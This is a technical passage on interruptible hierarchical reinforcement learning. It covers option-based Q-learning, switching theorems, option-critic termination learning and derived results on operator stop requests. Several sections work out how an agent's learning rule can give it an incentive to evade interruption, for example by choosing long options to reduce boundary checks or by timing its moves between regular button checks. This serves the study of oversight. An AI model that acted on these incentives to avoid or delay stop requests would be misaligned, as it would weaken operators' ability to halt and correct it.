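The second test was a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner and small cliffs along the border, each with a penalty of 2. Four options moved the agent up, down, left or right until it reached the border. They could take it to the goal by a shortest route, but only through the cliffs. During training, the agent ran each option to the border, while Q(β) learned values as if the options stopped earlier. Q(β) did better than both versions of the ordinary update and was the only method to beat the best policy that ran every option to the border. Its results improved as the target termination probability rose.

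### An outside interruption shortens the trace

The fixed-point theorem also covers outside interruptions if the agent handles them correctly. The following argument is an unpublished derivation. Suppose that an operator takes over in state sᵢ with probability p = θI(sᵢ), and that the agent ends the sum just before the first imposed action. The trace coefficient becomes

cᵢ = (1 − p) (1 − ζ(sᵢ)) (1 − β(sᵢ) + β(sᵢ) μ(o | sᵢ))

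This is the coefficient the agent would have if its behaviour termination were ζ + p − ζp instead of ζ. The fixed point does not depend on the behaviour termination, so interruptions do not change the learned values.

Interruptions still slow learning. If γ is 0.9 and every trace coefficient is 0.9, then η is about 0.47, so one average update removes more than half of the largest error. If an operator interrupts with probability 0.9 at each step, the coefficients fall to 0.09 and η rises to about 0.89, close to the factor of 0.9 for one-step updates. The agent also makes no update when the operator overrides the first action.

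The agent has to leave out the imposed actions because the theorem averages over the option's own policy. Suppose the robot has correct values, walks from cell 0 to cell 4 and is then held still for three steps. Each held step produces an error of 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.590, or about −0.059. If the agent keeps these errors in the sum, they lower the target for cell 0 by 0.9⁴ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) × 0.059, or about 0.105, from 0.387 to 0.282. SMDP Q-learning gives the same wrong value.

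Ending the sum early keeps the step that brought the robot to cell 4 in the record, along with the estimated value of continuing from there. The agent loses only what happened afterwards, so ending early does not cause the bias that comes from discarding interrupted runs.

The experiments provide little evidence about how fast an interrupted agent would learn. Harutyunyan and colleagues mainly wanted to learn about short options from long runs. An agent interrupted by an operator must instead learn about long options from short runs, which they warned may be less efficient.

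### Which proofs exist

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved their theorems for average updates. They left open whether the method converges for an agent learning online, which has to use individual runs, though it did converge in their experiments. No proof seems to have appeared since, so a designer who needs a proven guarantee has to use the one-step method.

Progress on convergence proofs for one-step intra-option learning has mostly been for agents that maximise average reward per step. Wan and colleagues published a proof in 2021, but in 2024 they identified gaps in it and gave a full proof under weaker conditions. These conditions allow the best policy to settle in one part of the environment and never visit the rest.

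These average-reward proofs do not fit well with a rising interruption ceiling. They require the agent to spread its updates fairly evenly over its estimates, and the 2021 version limits how much more often the agent may visit one state-option pair than another. If an operator requests an interruption on every visit to a cell and θ approaches 1, the agent takes the option's own action on a share of visits that shrinks towards zero. The discounted theorem allows this because it requires only infinitely many updates. An average-reward agent might need a ceiling whose limit is below 1, or an operator who does not request an interruption on every visit.

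*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first bounds on how quickly such methods learn. For both whole-option and intra-option learning, the average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds of updates. The whole-option bound has an extra term because that method has to estimate how long options last, which interruptions distort. Both bounds assume that the agent updates every state-option pair in every round with fresh samples, as it could in a simulator. Saha and colleagues left uneven updates to future work, so there is still no bound on how much an operator slows down an agent that learns from its own experience.

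### Options that remember or choose at random

The intra-option update doesn't work for semi-Markov options, because the agent has to complete these options before it can evaluate them. Interruptions prevent the agent from completing them, so it faces the problems of whole-option learning again.

A designer can often make the option Markov by adding its memory to the state. If the crossing option has a time-out of twelve steps, the robot could keep a separate estimate for each combination of cell and number of steps used. With eleven cells, it would need up to 132 estimates instead of 11.

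Saha and colleagues analysed a similar construction using reward machines, which are small automata that track progress through a task. Combining the automaton's state with the environment's state makes the rewards Markov. In their analysis, the error bound grows with the logarithm of the automaton's size for intra-option learning, but in proportion to its size for whole-option learning.

Options that choose actions at random need a different correction. Suppose an option goes left or right with equal probability, and going left earns 1 while going right earns 0, so the option is worth 0.5. If an operator forces the agent to go right half the time, the agent goes left only a quarter of the time. Both actions are consistent with the option, so an agent that treats all steps alike would learn a value of 0.25.

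Wan and colleagues' 2021 method multiplies each update by an importance weight, which is the probability that the option being evaluated would choose the action divided by the probability that the running option would choose it. This corrects for differences between options but not for an operator's interruptions. To do that, the agent must divide by the probability of the action under its actual, interrupted behaviour. In the example, the weights are then 0.5/0.25 = 2 for left and 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67 for right, and the estimate returns to 0.5.

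These weights become extreme as the ceiling rises. If the operator forces the agent right 99 per cent of the time, the agent goes left once in 200 steps, and each of those steps has a weight of 100. The weight also contains θ, so the individual update fails El Mhamdi and colleagues' test even though it is correct on average. A simpler solution is to mark the forced steps and skip them. The remaining actions come from the running option, so the 2021 weights are correct again.

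### Neural networks and policy gradients

All these guarantees assume a separate estimate for each state and option. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one state changes the estimates in others. Interruptions can then affect the result by changing how much learning happens in each state.

For example, suppose a simple network has to give two cells the same value for an option, although the correct values are 1 and 0. If the agent learns equally often in both cells, the estimate settles at 0.5. If an operator blocks nine-tenths of the option's own moves in the first cell, the agent makes ten updates in the second cell for every one in the first, and the estimate falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. Each update is correct for its own cell, but the shared estimate depends on the interruptions.

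Wan and colleagues do not cover function approximation, the general term for such shared estimates, in the proofs in either paper, and they warn in the later one that the convergence guarantee may not hold with it. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested Q(β) with shared estimates in a game where the player steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. Q(β) learned well and beat a version that used the same termination condition for behaviour and target, but it did no better than an ordinary update trained on full-length options, with interruption allowed only in testing.

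Option-critic methods also learn the options themselves. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) combines an off-policy intra-option update for the values with policy-gradient steps that improve each option's policy. Its convergence proof guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The theorem for intra-option Q-learning requires fixed options, so it does not cover this method.

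Interruptions might affect such a method less than a policy-gradient method that learns from total reward. If the value estimates ignore imposed actions, the reward lost during an interruption does not make earlier actions look worse. But interruptions still influence which states the agent visits, and therefore where it improves its options. When the options share a network, this can change the options the agent learns and which local optimum it reaches.

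## When does it pay an agent to abandon its own option?

An agent gains by abandoning an option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again. In the Carry example, an agent at B would earn 0.4 by continuing and 0.8 by switching to Return, so being able to switch there would raise Carry's value from 0.7 to 0.9. The same comparison determines whether an agent can gain when an operator stops it partway through an option.

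### The interruption theorem

Suppose an agent follows a policy over options μ. It has an accurate value Q(s, o) for running option o from state s to its end and then following μ. Partway through a Markov option, the agent can compare the value of continuing, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again:

V(s) = Σ μ(o′ | s) Q(s, o′)

The sum runs over the options o′ that the agent may start in s. Under self-interruption, the agent drops its option o in any state s where V(s) is greater than Q(s, o). Sutton and colleagues proved that self-interruption never lowers the value of any state. It raises the value of every state from which the agent has some chance of dropping an option.

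The agent keeps the same rule for picking options. Only the termination conditions change, with the termination probability β rising to 1 at the switching points. The agent doesn't have to switch wherever switching would help, so it can limit itself to states whose values it knows. The theorem also covers semi-Markov options, provided that the value of continuing is calculated given the option's history.

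V(s) is an average over the agent's usual choices, so the theorem applies even if the agent chooses badly. An agent that picks between Carry and Return at random would get 0.6 on average by choosing again at B, which is still better than 0.4.

The proof begins with an agent that shortens only its first option and then goes back to its old behaviour. If a run never reaches a switching point, shortening the option makes no difference. If a run does reach one, in state s′, the rewards up to that point are the same as before. The agent now chooses again, which is worth V(s′). Under its old behaviour, it would have ended the option there with probability β(s′) and otherwise continued, which is worth

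β(s′) V(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o)

This is at most V(s′), because Q(s′, o) is below V(s′) at every switching point. Shortening the first option therefore does not lower the expected return. By the same argument, neither does shortening the second, the third and so on. As more options are shortened, discounting shrinks the contribution of the unshortened remainder toward zero, so in the limit the result holds for an agent that always switches. Sutton, Singh and colleagues gave an earlier version of this proof in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* and noted that it also works for an agent that switches directly to any option with a higher value than continuing.

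The theorem depends on accurate values. Suppose a robot stands between two equally good doors, and small errors in its values make the right-hand door look better from one cell and the left-hand door better from the next cell to the right. A robot that reconsiders at every step would move back and forth between the two cells forever, whereas one that commits to either door would reach it.

### How much switching can save

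In Sutton and colleagues' task with seven landmarks, an agent had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, moving 0.01 units in any direction at each step. One landmark coincided with the goal, so the agent could get there by running from landmark to landmark. The best such route took 600 steps. With self-interruption, the agent cut corners by turning towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, and the journey took 474 steps. The shortest possible route took 425, so switching early removed 126 of the 175 extra steps that came from following each option to its end. The agent used the values it already had and did no further planning.

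In a second task, the agent had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option took the mass to position 1, and the other took it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to position 2. Each option ended only when the mass was almost motionless and almost exactly at the option's target. An agent that ran both options to their ends took over 200 steps, because it had to brake at position 1, which the task did not require, and then accelerate again. With self-interruption, the agent could start the second option while the mass was still moving, and it needed only 121 steps.

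An experiment in the earlier paper tested self-interruption in an environment that changes while an option is running. A simulated plane had to observe several sites and return to base before it ran out of fuel. The sky over each site switched at random between cloudy and clear, and the plane earned a reward only if the sky was clear when it arrived. Running out of fuel carried a penalty of 100 points. The full problem had about 24 billion state-action combinations, too many to solve directly. Using options that flew the plane to a given site or to the base reduced this to 874,800, few enough to solve exactly.

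Over 100 simulated missions, an agent that could change destination in mid-flight earned significantly more than one that flew every leg to its end. Both beat a planner that assumed the weather would stay the same, searched for the best complete tour, and searched again whenever the weather changed. That planner also reconsidered in mid-flight, so reconsidering often was not enough unless the values used to compare the choices also allowed for future changes in the weather.

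In the extreme case, the agent reconsiders at every step and always picks the option with the highest value. It may then never follow an option for more than one step. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options are still useful, because an agent can often compute the values of a few long options much faster than those of all single actions.

### Agents that maximise average reward

Wan and colleagues extended the theorem in 2021 to agents that maximise their average reward per step in a task that never ends. These agents use differential values, which sum the differences between each reward and the long-run average. These values are determined only up to a constant shared by all states and options, which cancels when the agent compares continuing with choosing again. Switching when choosing again has a higher value never lowers the average reward, and it raises the average if the agent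 keeps returning to points where it makes such a switch.

In a test in the four-rooms environment, the goal was not in a hallway and the agent had only hallway options. If the agent had to finish each option, its best plan was to go to the lower hallway and rely on random moves near it to reach the goal. If it could switch options early, it could head for the lower hallway from another direction and drop that option as it passed the goal. Over 30 runs of 400,000 steps each, the agent that could switch early had a higher reward rate.

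An agent that abandons options while it is still learning needs a method that updates after every step, because an abandoned option leaves an incomplete record, like one that an operator cuts short.

### Ending options more often

The interruption theorem concerns options that end only where switching is better. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved a related result about ending options more often in general. Suppose two agents have the same options and always choose the one with the highest value when an option ends. If the first agent's options are at least as likely to end in every state as the second's, the first agent's values are at least as high.

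An agent whose option has just ended can pick the same option again, so choosing the best available option is never worse than continuing. This argument fails if the agent chooses at random, because more frequent endings could then make it keep changing direction.

The result applies to values that an agent has learned perfectly. During learning, more decisions mean more chances to make a mistake. In their ball-steering game, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that intermediate termination probabilities gave the best results overall. Values that assumed the option would end at every step led to slightly better play only at the end of training.

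### Two ways to lose by committing

Reconsidering at every step does not recover everything that an agent loses by committing to its options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the loss has two parts:

- the execution loss, which arises because the agent cannot switch options partway;
- the policy loss, which arises because the agent learned which options to choose on the assumption that it could not switch.

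Their analysis separates two roles of an option's termination condition, β. The condition defines the option's purpose by marking where its rewards stop counting, and it determines when the agent may choose again. If a designer set β to 1 everywhere so that the agent could reconsider at every step, an option for crossing a room would become an option for taking one step. Liu and Jing therefore give each option a second function that determines only when the agent reconsiders. A robot crossing the room can then review its choice in every cell while the option's goal remains the far door.

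The Carry example shows that either loss can occur without the other. Suppose the agent's only alternative to Carry is worth 0.65. A committed agent chooses Carry and earns 0.7. It would earn 0.9 if it could switch at B, so the whole loss of 0.2 is an execution loss. Now suppose the alternative is worth 0.75. The committed agent rates Carry at 0.7 and chooses the alternative, so it never reaches B and permission to switch there would not help. An agent that learned its values assuming it could switch would choose Carry and earn 0.9, so the committed agent's whole loss of 0.15 is a policy loss.

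Liu and Jing's example contains both losses. An agent has to walk around a large obstacle, through a corridor on the left or one on the right, and loses one point per step. Each of its options leads to a cell exactly five steps away. When the agent enters the corner at the start of either corridor, a shortcut carries it forward half the time. The left shortcut skips two cells, and the right one leads to the far end of the corridor, five steps from the goal.

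| How the agent learned to choose options | Runs each option to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| For running each option to its end | −12 | −11 |
| For choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that runs every option to its end gains nothing from either shortcut, because it walks back to the cell it was heading for. The left-hand route takes 12 steps and the right-hand route takes 14, so the agent learns to go left. If it is then allowed to choose again at every step, it stops walking back, which saves two steps half the time and raises its average return from −12 to −11.

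An agent that learns its choices with switching allowed at every step goes right instead, taking one step to the corner. If the shortcut fails, it steps out and back in to try again, which adds two steps on average. It then needs five more steps to reach the goal, for a total of eight. The execution loss is therefore 1 and the policy loss is 3. An agent that learns to rely on switching and then has to finish its options can do worse than before, as in the remaining entry, −14.

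For a two-level hierarchy, in which one policy chooses among options and each option chooses actions, Liu and Jing proved that the four returns always fall in this order, though some may be equal. Two of the comparisons hold by definition, because each way of choosing is the best for the execution it was learned for. The third, −11 against −12, follows from reasoning similar to the original interruption theorem's, though that theorem concerns only the execution loss.

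### Results with learned options

Liu and Jing tested these ideas in the four rooms with option-critic, which learns both the options and how to choose among them. They used two versions of the grid, where a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring cell or to a random cell anywhere in the grid, respectively. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when these random moves occurred with probability 1/3, with standard deviations across ten trained policies.

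| Grid and number of options | Runs options to their ends | Same agent, chooses at every step | Learned to choose at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring cell, 4 options | 48.8 ± 38.8 | 41.8 ± 35.1 | 16.5 ± 1.8 |
| Neighbouring cell, 8 options | 28.9 ± 4.4 | 23.4 ± 3.2 | 16.8 ± 2.1 |
| Any cell, 4 options | 138.4 ± 34.6 | 110.2 ± 29.9 | 72.7 ± 17.3 |
| Any cell, 8 options | 131.3 ± 27.7 | 104.8 ± 18.5 | 69.1 ± 11.6 |

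The averages fell from left to right in all twelve settings that Liu and Jing tried, although the spreads often overlapped. The improvement in the last column reflects more than the policy loss in the theorem. The theorem assumes fixed options, but these agents learned their own, and the two groups may have learned different ones.

The gain from switching alone was largest where sudden changes made an agent's current goal pointless. In one simulation, an upper level chose target positions for a four-legged robot and a lower level controlled its joints. During testing, the robot had a 10 per cent chance every ten steps of being moved to a random place on the map. Choosing a new target at every step raised the success rate from 49.1 ± 5.9 to 72.1 ± 2.9 per cent, with no further training. In one recorded run, a robot that had to finish its current target first stood almost still for 13 steps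 after such a move. Without random moves, the success rate rose only from 91.7 ± 1.4 to 94.0 ± 1.1 per cent.

Learned termination conditions made little difference to the average reward of a simulated running robot. With two options, the robot averaged 2,257 ± 506 with learned termination and 2,269 ± 607 when it chose an option at every step. With eight options, the averages were 2,111 ± 698 and 2,268 ± 636.

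Liu and Jing warn that an agent may do worse if it starts switching at every step before it has learned to choose well among its options. Their result on such switching assumes that the agent already makes the best choices for the way it was running its options. The interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues does not need this assumption, because the agent switches only where choosing again is worth more than continuing the current option.

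### Why agents should still practise whole options

An agent can benefit from choosing again at every step, but Liu and Jing found that agents learned less well when they did so from the beginning of training. In both of the four-room settings that they compared most closely, these agents needed more steps to reach the goal than agents that practised whole options.

Their explanation of the result is that if the agent keeps switching, an option rarely reaches its own end, and other options choose many of the actions that follow. The agent then has little evidence about where the option leads, so the option is hard to improve.

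Their best method in most settings lets the agent run each option to its end while collecting data but learns the choice among options as though the agent could switch at every step:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

This is the intra-option update with β set to 1 in the target. Like Q(β), it lets the termination condition the agent follows differ from the one used in the target. After training, the agent chooses again at every step.

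A second method trains the options first, freezes them and then trains the choice among them with switching at every step. It improved on the original agents in all twelve settings but usually did worse than the first method. Liu and Jing suggest that the new choices led the agent into situations where the frozen options had little training.

An operator who often ends options early would disrupt practice in a similar way, though Liu and Jing did not test outside interruptions. Intra-option Q-learning avoids learning wrong values when the options are fixed, but an agent that also has to learn the options still needs enough experience of where they lead.

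### When a hierarchy has more than two levels

In a hierarchy with more than two levels, an option can choose among smaller options. Choosing again from the top is then not always best, even with accurate values and the best choice at the top level. Liu and Jing proved that choosing again from the top is best if every choice available at a lower level is also available at the top. This condition is unnecessary in a two-level hierarchy.

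Switching can fail without it, as in this example with illustrative numbers. A robot makes choices at three levels. At the top, it chooses between "deliver" and "recharge". If it chooses "deliver", it then chooses between the lift and the corridor. The robot is on its way to the lift, and continuing is worth 10 for the task as a whole.

If the robot chooses again from the top, it can pick "recharge", which is worth 7, or "deliver". The delivery option has its own reward, based only on speed, so it would now send the robot down the corridor. From the robot's present position, the corridor is faster but uses more of the battery, and it is worth only 6 for the task as a whole. Choosing again is therefore worth at most 7, and the robot loses 3 by reconsidering. If it could choose the lift directly from the top, choosing again would be worth at least 10.

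Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which deciding again from the top leads to a worse path than continuing with the lower-level choice. This happens because the levels have different rewards, so a lower level can make choices that are good for its own task but bad for the whole.

### When an operator's interruption is a gain

None of these papers applies its results to outside interruption. The argument from here on is an unpublished derivation that combines their results with the earlier ones on safe interruptibility.

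When an operator ends an option in state s, the agent can gain only the difference between the value of choosing again and the value it would have had anyway. If U(s, o) is the value of arriving in s with option o running, then this gain is

g(s, o) = max Q(s, o′) − U(s, o) = (1 − β(s)) [ max Q(s, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The gain is never negative, and it is 0 wherever the option would have ended anyway or was already the best choice. For an agent running Carry under call-and-return execution, the gain at B is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The agent reaches B half the time and is interrupted there with probability δ, so the average gain is 0.2δ. This equals the error that arose in the earlier example when the agent cut an interrupted run at B and added the value of the best option.

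The gain in that example existed only in the agent's records, because the interruption ended the episode with a reward of 0. The gain is real if the operator ends Carry at B and immediately returns control, since the agent then switches to Return and earns 0.8. Interruptions of this kind raise the true value of Carry to 0.7 + 0.2δ. If the alternative to Carry is worth 0.75 and δ is above 1/4, an agent that maximises its actual reward will choose Carry, because the operator is likely enough to end it when switching to Return is better than continuing.

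An agent that can already switch at every step has no such gain. It arrives at B with a value of 0.8 whether or not the operator ends Carry, so its estimate for Carry is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × [(1 − δ) × 0.8 + δ × 0.8] = 0.9

This is the same for every δ, and it is also the true value of Carry to an uninterrupted agent that can switch.

The agent must account for switching in the values it learns as well as in its later behaviour. Suppose an agent switches freely in use but learned its values as though it had to finish every option, adding the best option's value whenever an operator cut a run short. It still values Carry at 0.7 + 0.2δ, although Carry is worth 0.9 to it whatever δ is. If the alternative is worth 0.85, the agent chooses it when δ is below 3/4 and Carry when δ is above 3/4, so its choice depends on how often people interrupted it during training.

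Liu and Jing's learning target avoids this dependence. It is the intra-option Q-learning target with β = 1, so the guarantee for that method applies under the same conditions, including a fixed set of options.

### The losses that free switching leaves

An agent that can switch options freely gains nothing from being released from one, but an interruption policy can still cause it a loss. Suppose again that an interruption at B ends the episode with a reward of 0. The table compares the estimates for Carry under two ways of recording such a run.

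| Agent | Cut the run, add the best option's value | Charge the interrupted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Must finish Carry | 0.7 + 0.2δ | 0.7 − 0.2δ |
| Can switch at every step | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.4δ |

If the agent counts the interrupted outcome as a result of choosing Carry, the freely switching agent loses twice as much reward from each interruption, because it would otherwise have earned 0.8 from B instead of 0.4. With an alternative worth 0.75, it stops choosing Carry once δ exceeds 3/8, even though Carry would be better without interruptions. An agent that can switch freely may therefore have no reason to seek interruptions but a stronger reason to avoid them.

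Delays also cause losses. If an operator holds the robot still for three steps at cell 4, its value falls from 0.590 to 0.729 × 0.590, or about 0.430. Letting the robot switch options doesn't reduce this loss, because the crossing was already its best option. The robot still has to leave the imposed steps out of its updates.

An agent can also gain from an interruption policy that does something its options cannot. An agent with only hallway options has no direct way to reach a goal in the middle of a room. If an operator steers it there, the agent gains from the interruption even if it can switch options at every step. Adding all single-step actions to its options removes this gain, because the agent can then behave optimally without help.

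In a deeper hierarchy, an interruption can leave the agent worse off even if it takes no time. If an operator ends the three-level robot's trip to the lift and makes it choose again at the top level, the value of its situation falls from 10 to 7.

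## How does the spacing of interruption points change what the agent learns?

A designer can let an operator interrupt the agent at every step, at every kth step, or only at option boundaries. Wider spacing increases the delay before a stop request takes effect. It also changes what the agent learns if its learning rule counts the reward lost to interruptions. When interruptions happen only at boundaries, such an agent learns to prefer long options because they give the operator fewer chances to stop it. An off-policy agent with correct targets does not learn this preference.

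Unless a source is named, the waiting-time formula, the preference for long options, its link to learned termination and the worked examples are unpublished derivations.

### How long a stop request waits

Suppose an operator presses the stop button at a random moment and the request takes effect at the next option boundary. If the current option lasts L steps, the request is equally likely to arrive at any of its L decision times. A request at the first decision time takes effect immediately, and a request at any later one waits between 1 and L − 1 steps, so the average wait is (L − 1)/2 steps.

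Long options take up more of the agent's time, so a random request is more likely to arrive during one. If a fraction P(L) of all options last L steps, the probability that the request arrives during an option of that length is L P(L) / E[L], where E stands for an average over options. Averaging the wait with these probabilities gives

mean wait = ½ ( E[L²] / E[L] − 1 )

The table applies the formula to three agents whose options all last ten steps on average.

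| Length of options | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 steps | 4.5 steps | 9 steps |
| End with probability 1/10 after each step | 9 steps | No limit |
| 1 step (probability 0.9) or 91 steps (probability 0.1) | About 41 steps | 90 steps |

In the last row, nine out of ten options are single actions, but the agent spends 91 per cent of its time in the long ones. An operator who knew only the average length would badly underestimate the delay. The formula applies when requests are unrelated to what the agent is doing. If operators mostly press the button when a long option goes wrong, the wait is even longer.

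The interruption ceiling θ adds to the delay. If the operator keeps the button pressed and θ is 0.9, the agent ignores the request at an average of 0.11 boundaries before it obeys. After each failure, the operator has to wait for another whole option to finish, so the mean wait here increases by about 1.1 steps. At θ = 0.5, the mean wait increases by ten steps.

If the agent instead reads the button every k steps and can stop partway through an option, the mean wait is (k − 1)/2 steps and the longest is k − 1, whatever the options are. With k = 5, the mean wait is two steps and the longest is four.

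### Why boundary checks favour long options

Suppose a task takes five steps and gives an undiscounted reward of 1 on completion. At each interruption point, the operator interrupts with probability 0.1, which ends the task with no reward. If these points come only at the start of each option, an agent that does the task as five one-step options finishes uninterrupted with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. An agent that does it as one five-step option finishes uninterrupted 90 per cent of the time.

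The next table shows three learners' estimated values for the two ways of doing the task. Each cell gives the estimate for single steps throughout, then the estimate for the five-step option. The estimates leave out the check at the start, which is the same for both. Sarsa and Q-learning here make one update per option and include the effect of any interruption during an option in that option's value, while intra-option Q-learning skips imposed steps.

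| When the operator can interrupt | Sarsa over options | Q-learning over options | Intra-option Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1 / 0.66 | 1 / 1 |
| Before every second step | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1 / 0.81 | 1 / 1 |
| Only at option boundaries | 0.66 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Sarsa counts every interruption, so its estimates depend on the number of checks during the task. The agent can reduce that number by choosing a longer option only in the bottom row. Q-learning over whole options counts only the interruptions inside an option, so it undervalues the long option in the first two rows.

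The incentive to avoid checks can outweigh a real loss of reward. Suppose that the five-step option follows a rigid plan and earns a reward of only 0.8. An uninterrupted agent should use single steps, but an agent trained by Sarsa with boundary checks values single steps at 0.66 and the option at 0.8, so it chooses the option. It would do so for any reward above 0.66, giving up as much as a third of its reward to avoid four checks. In general, if each check leads to an interruption with probability p, the agent would accept as little as (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of the full reward to avoid n − 1 checks.

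Storing requests weakens the incentive to choose longer options in tasks that continue indefinitely. Suppose a request arrives with probability 0.1 at each step and each interruption carries a fixed penalty. If the agent checks only the current signal when it reaches a boundary, one-step options lead to an average of 0.1 interruptions per step and five-step options lead to 0.02. If the agent stores requests until the next boundary, five-step options lead to 0.082, because a request made during the option still takes effect at its end. This rate is still below 0.1 because several requests during one option cause only one interruption.

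An on-policy agent can learn to time its actions around regular checks. Suppose the robot crossing the room is due at cell 4 exactly when it reads the button, and an operator always asks it to stop there for three steps. With θ = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the possible stop multiplies the value of the crossing by 0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1, or about 0.756. Waiting one step at the doorway reduces the value less, multiplying it by 0.9. A Sarsa agent that keeps track of the clock therefore learns to wait and pass cell 4 between checks. Checking at random, with probability 1/5 at each step, prevents the agent from timing its crossing this way, but doubles the mean wait before the robot reads a stop request from two steps to four.

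### How an agent learns when to end its options

So far, the agent has chosen among options of fixed length. Some agents also learn their options' termination conditions, so interruptions could change the options themselves. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method, which learns each option's policy and termination condition together from the task's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options.

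The termination probability β is a smooth function of adjustable parameters ϑ. To see how these should change, rewrite the value of arriving in state s′ with option o running:

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′) = Q(s′, o) − β(s′) A(s′, o)

Here V(s′) is the value of choosing again, and A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the advantage of continuing. A small increase in β changes the value on arrival by −A times that increase. Bacon and colleagues proved that the gradient of the agent's total expected reward is a sum of such terms, each weighted by how often the agent arrives in that state with that option running. Later arrivals count for less because of discounting. The resulting update after each step is

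ϑ ← ϑ − α (∂β/∂ϑ) A(s′, o)

For an agent running Carry, continuing from B is worth 0.4 and choosing again is worth 0.8. The advantage of continuing is −0.4, so the update raises the probability that Carry ends at B. Bacon and colleagues note the similarity to self-interruption, which makes the same comparison but ends the option outright.

In a four-room environment, an agent learned options that were more likely to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as useful places to stop. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two agents that chose one action at a time.

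### Why learned options shrink

The unmodified update tends to produce options that end after every step. If the agent always picks the best option, V is the highest option value, so A is never positive and the update can never lower β, only raise it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* reports this shrinkage and calls it expected, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives the same explanation.

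Errors in the value estimates speed up the process. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that noise alone often makes another option look better during learning. If eight options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of the same size, the current option looks worse than at least one other seven times out of eight, and each time the update makes it more likely to end.

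When options become shorter, an operator who can interrupt only at the end of an option has less time to wait. If every option lasts one step, the wait is zero, but the agent loses the reduction in computation that longer options provide.

### Making it costly to switch

Bacon and colleagues counteracted the shrinkage in their Atari experiments by adding 0.01 to the advantage, so that an option nearly as good as the best one would continue. *When Waiting is not an Option* gives this margin a justification. Choosing an option takes computation, so the agent pays a deliberation cost η whenever it switches. The update becomes

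ϑ ← ϑ − α (∂β/∂ϑ) [ A(s′, o) + η ]

An option now becomes more likely to end only where choosing again is better by more than η.

Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its expected discounted duration is d = 1/(1 − γκ), and the average cost per step is η/d. With γ = 0.9, the average cost per step is η for an option that always ends after one step and 0.19η for an option with κ = 0.9.

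In tests on four Atari games, termination probabilities quickly rose to 100 per cent without a deliberation cost (η) and fell as the cost increased. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, an agent with the cost kept its options for long stretches and ended them at intersections. However, the right value of η was hard to find. With η = 0.02, a version of the method that counts only the next switching cost raised the final score in Hero from 2,625 to 20,100. A version that also counts later switching costs had scores in Hero ranging from 0 to 19,745 as η varied between 0.005 and 0.03.

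*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* uses the same cost to make a language model, gpt-oss-20b, switch its active group of sub-networks less often. The model had switched at more than half of the tokens (pieces of text) it produced. With the cost, it switched at fewer than 5 per cent and kept up to 90 per cent of its original accuracy.

Earlier work on planning used a similar margin. The interruption theorem covers a single round of shortening options, but that round changes the values, so switching may then be better in new places. *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)* (Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2014) gives conditions under which applying the rule repeatedly converges to an optimum. It also adds a term that favours longer options. *When Waiting is not an Option* shows that both this term and Bacon and colleagues' margin correspond to a deliberation cost that counts only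 the next switch.

### A boundary interruption acts as a deliberation cost

An operator who interrupts only at boundaries can have the same effect without intending to. Suppose that an interruption takes effect at a boundary with probability p and costs the agent c in expected reward. Ending an option is then worth V(s′) − pc instead of V(s′), and the value on arrival becomes

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) [ V(s′) − pc ] = Q(s′, o) − β(s′) [ A(s′, o) + pc ]

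This is the expression for a deliberation cost with η = pc. An agent that learns its termination conditions from the reward it actually receives will therefore lengthen its options, as it would if the designer had penalized switching.

For example, if p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the margin is 0.05, five times the one that Bacon and colleagues added on purpose. Suppose that continuing an option is worth 0.77 and choosing again is worth 0.80. The advantage of continuing is then −0.03, so without interruptions the option becomes more likely to end. Interruptions add the margin of 0.05, which brings the total to 0.02, so the option becomes more likely to continue.

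The incentive to use longer options grows as the agent becomes more obedient. If an operator requests an interruption at one boundary in five, then p = 0.2θ. With c = 0.5, the margin rises from 0.05 at θ = 0.5 towards 0.1 as θ approaches 1. As the options lengthen, the agent takes longer to respond to later stop requests.

Interruptions at every step do not have this effect. Suppose that a terminating override occurs with probability p whether or not the option was about to end, and leaves the agent with V(s′) − c. Then

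U(s′, o) = p [ V(s′) − c ] + (1 − p) [ Q(s′, o) − β(s′) A(s′, o) ]

The cost c no longer multiplies β, so it does not bias the agent towards continuing. The update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − p, so the agent learns its termination conditions more slowly as the ceiling rises.

With boundary checks, a designer can remove the incentive by keeping reward lost to interruptions out of the values. If the basic option-critic algorithm learns its values with intra-option Q-learning and leaves imposed behaviour out of its updates, A contains none of this lost reward. The Atari algorithm in *When Waiting is not an Option* is riskier because it adds up the actual rewards of several steps, sometimes past the end of an option, so reward lost in an interruption can enter the estimates. Even with correct values, interruptions affect where the agent adjusts its termination conditions.

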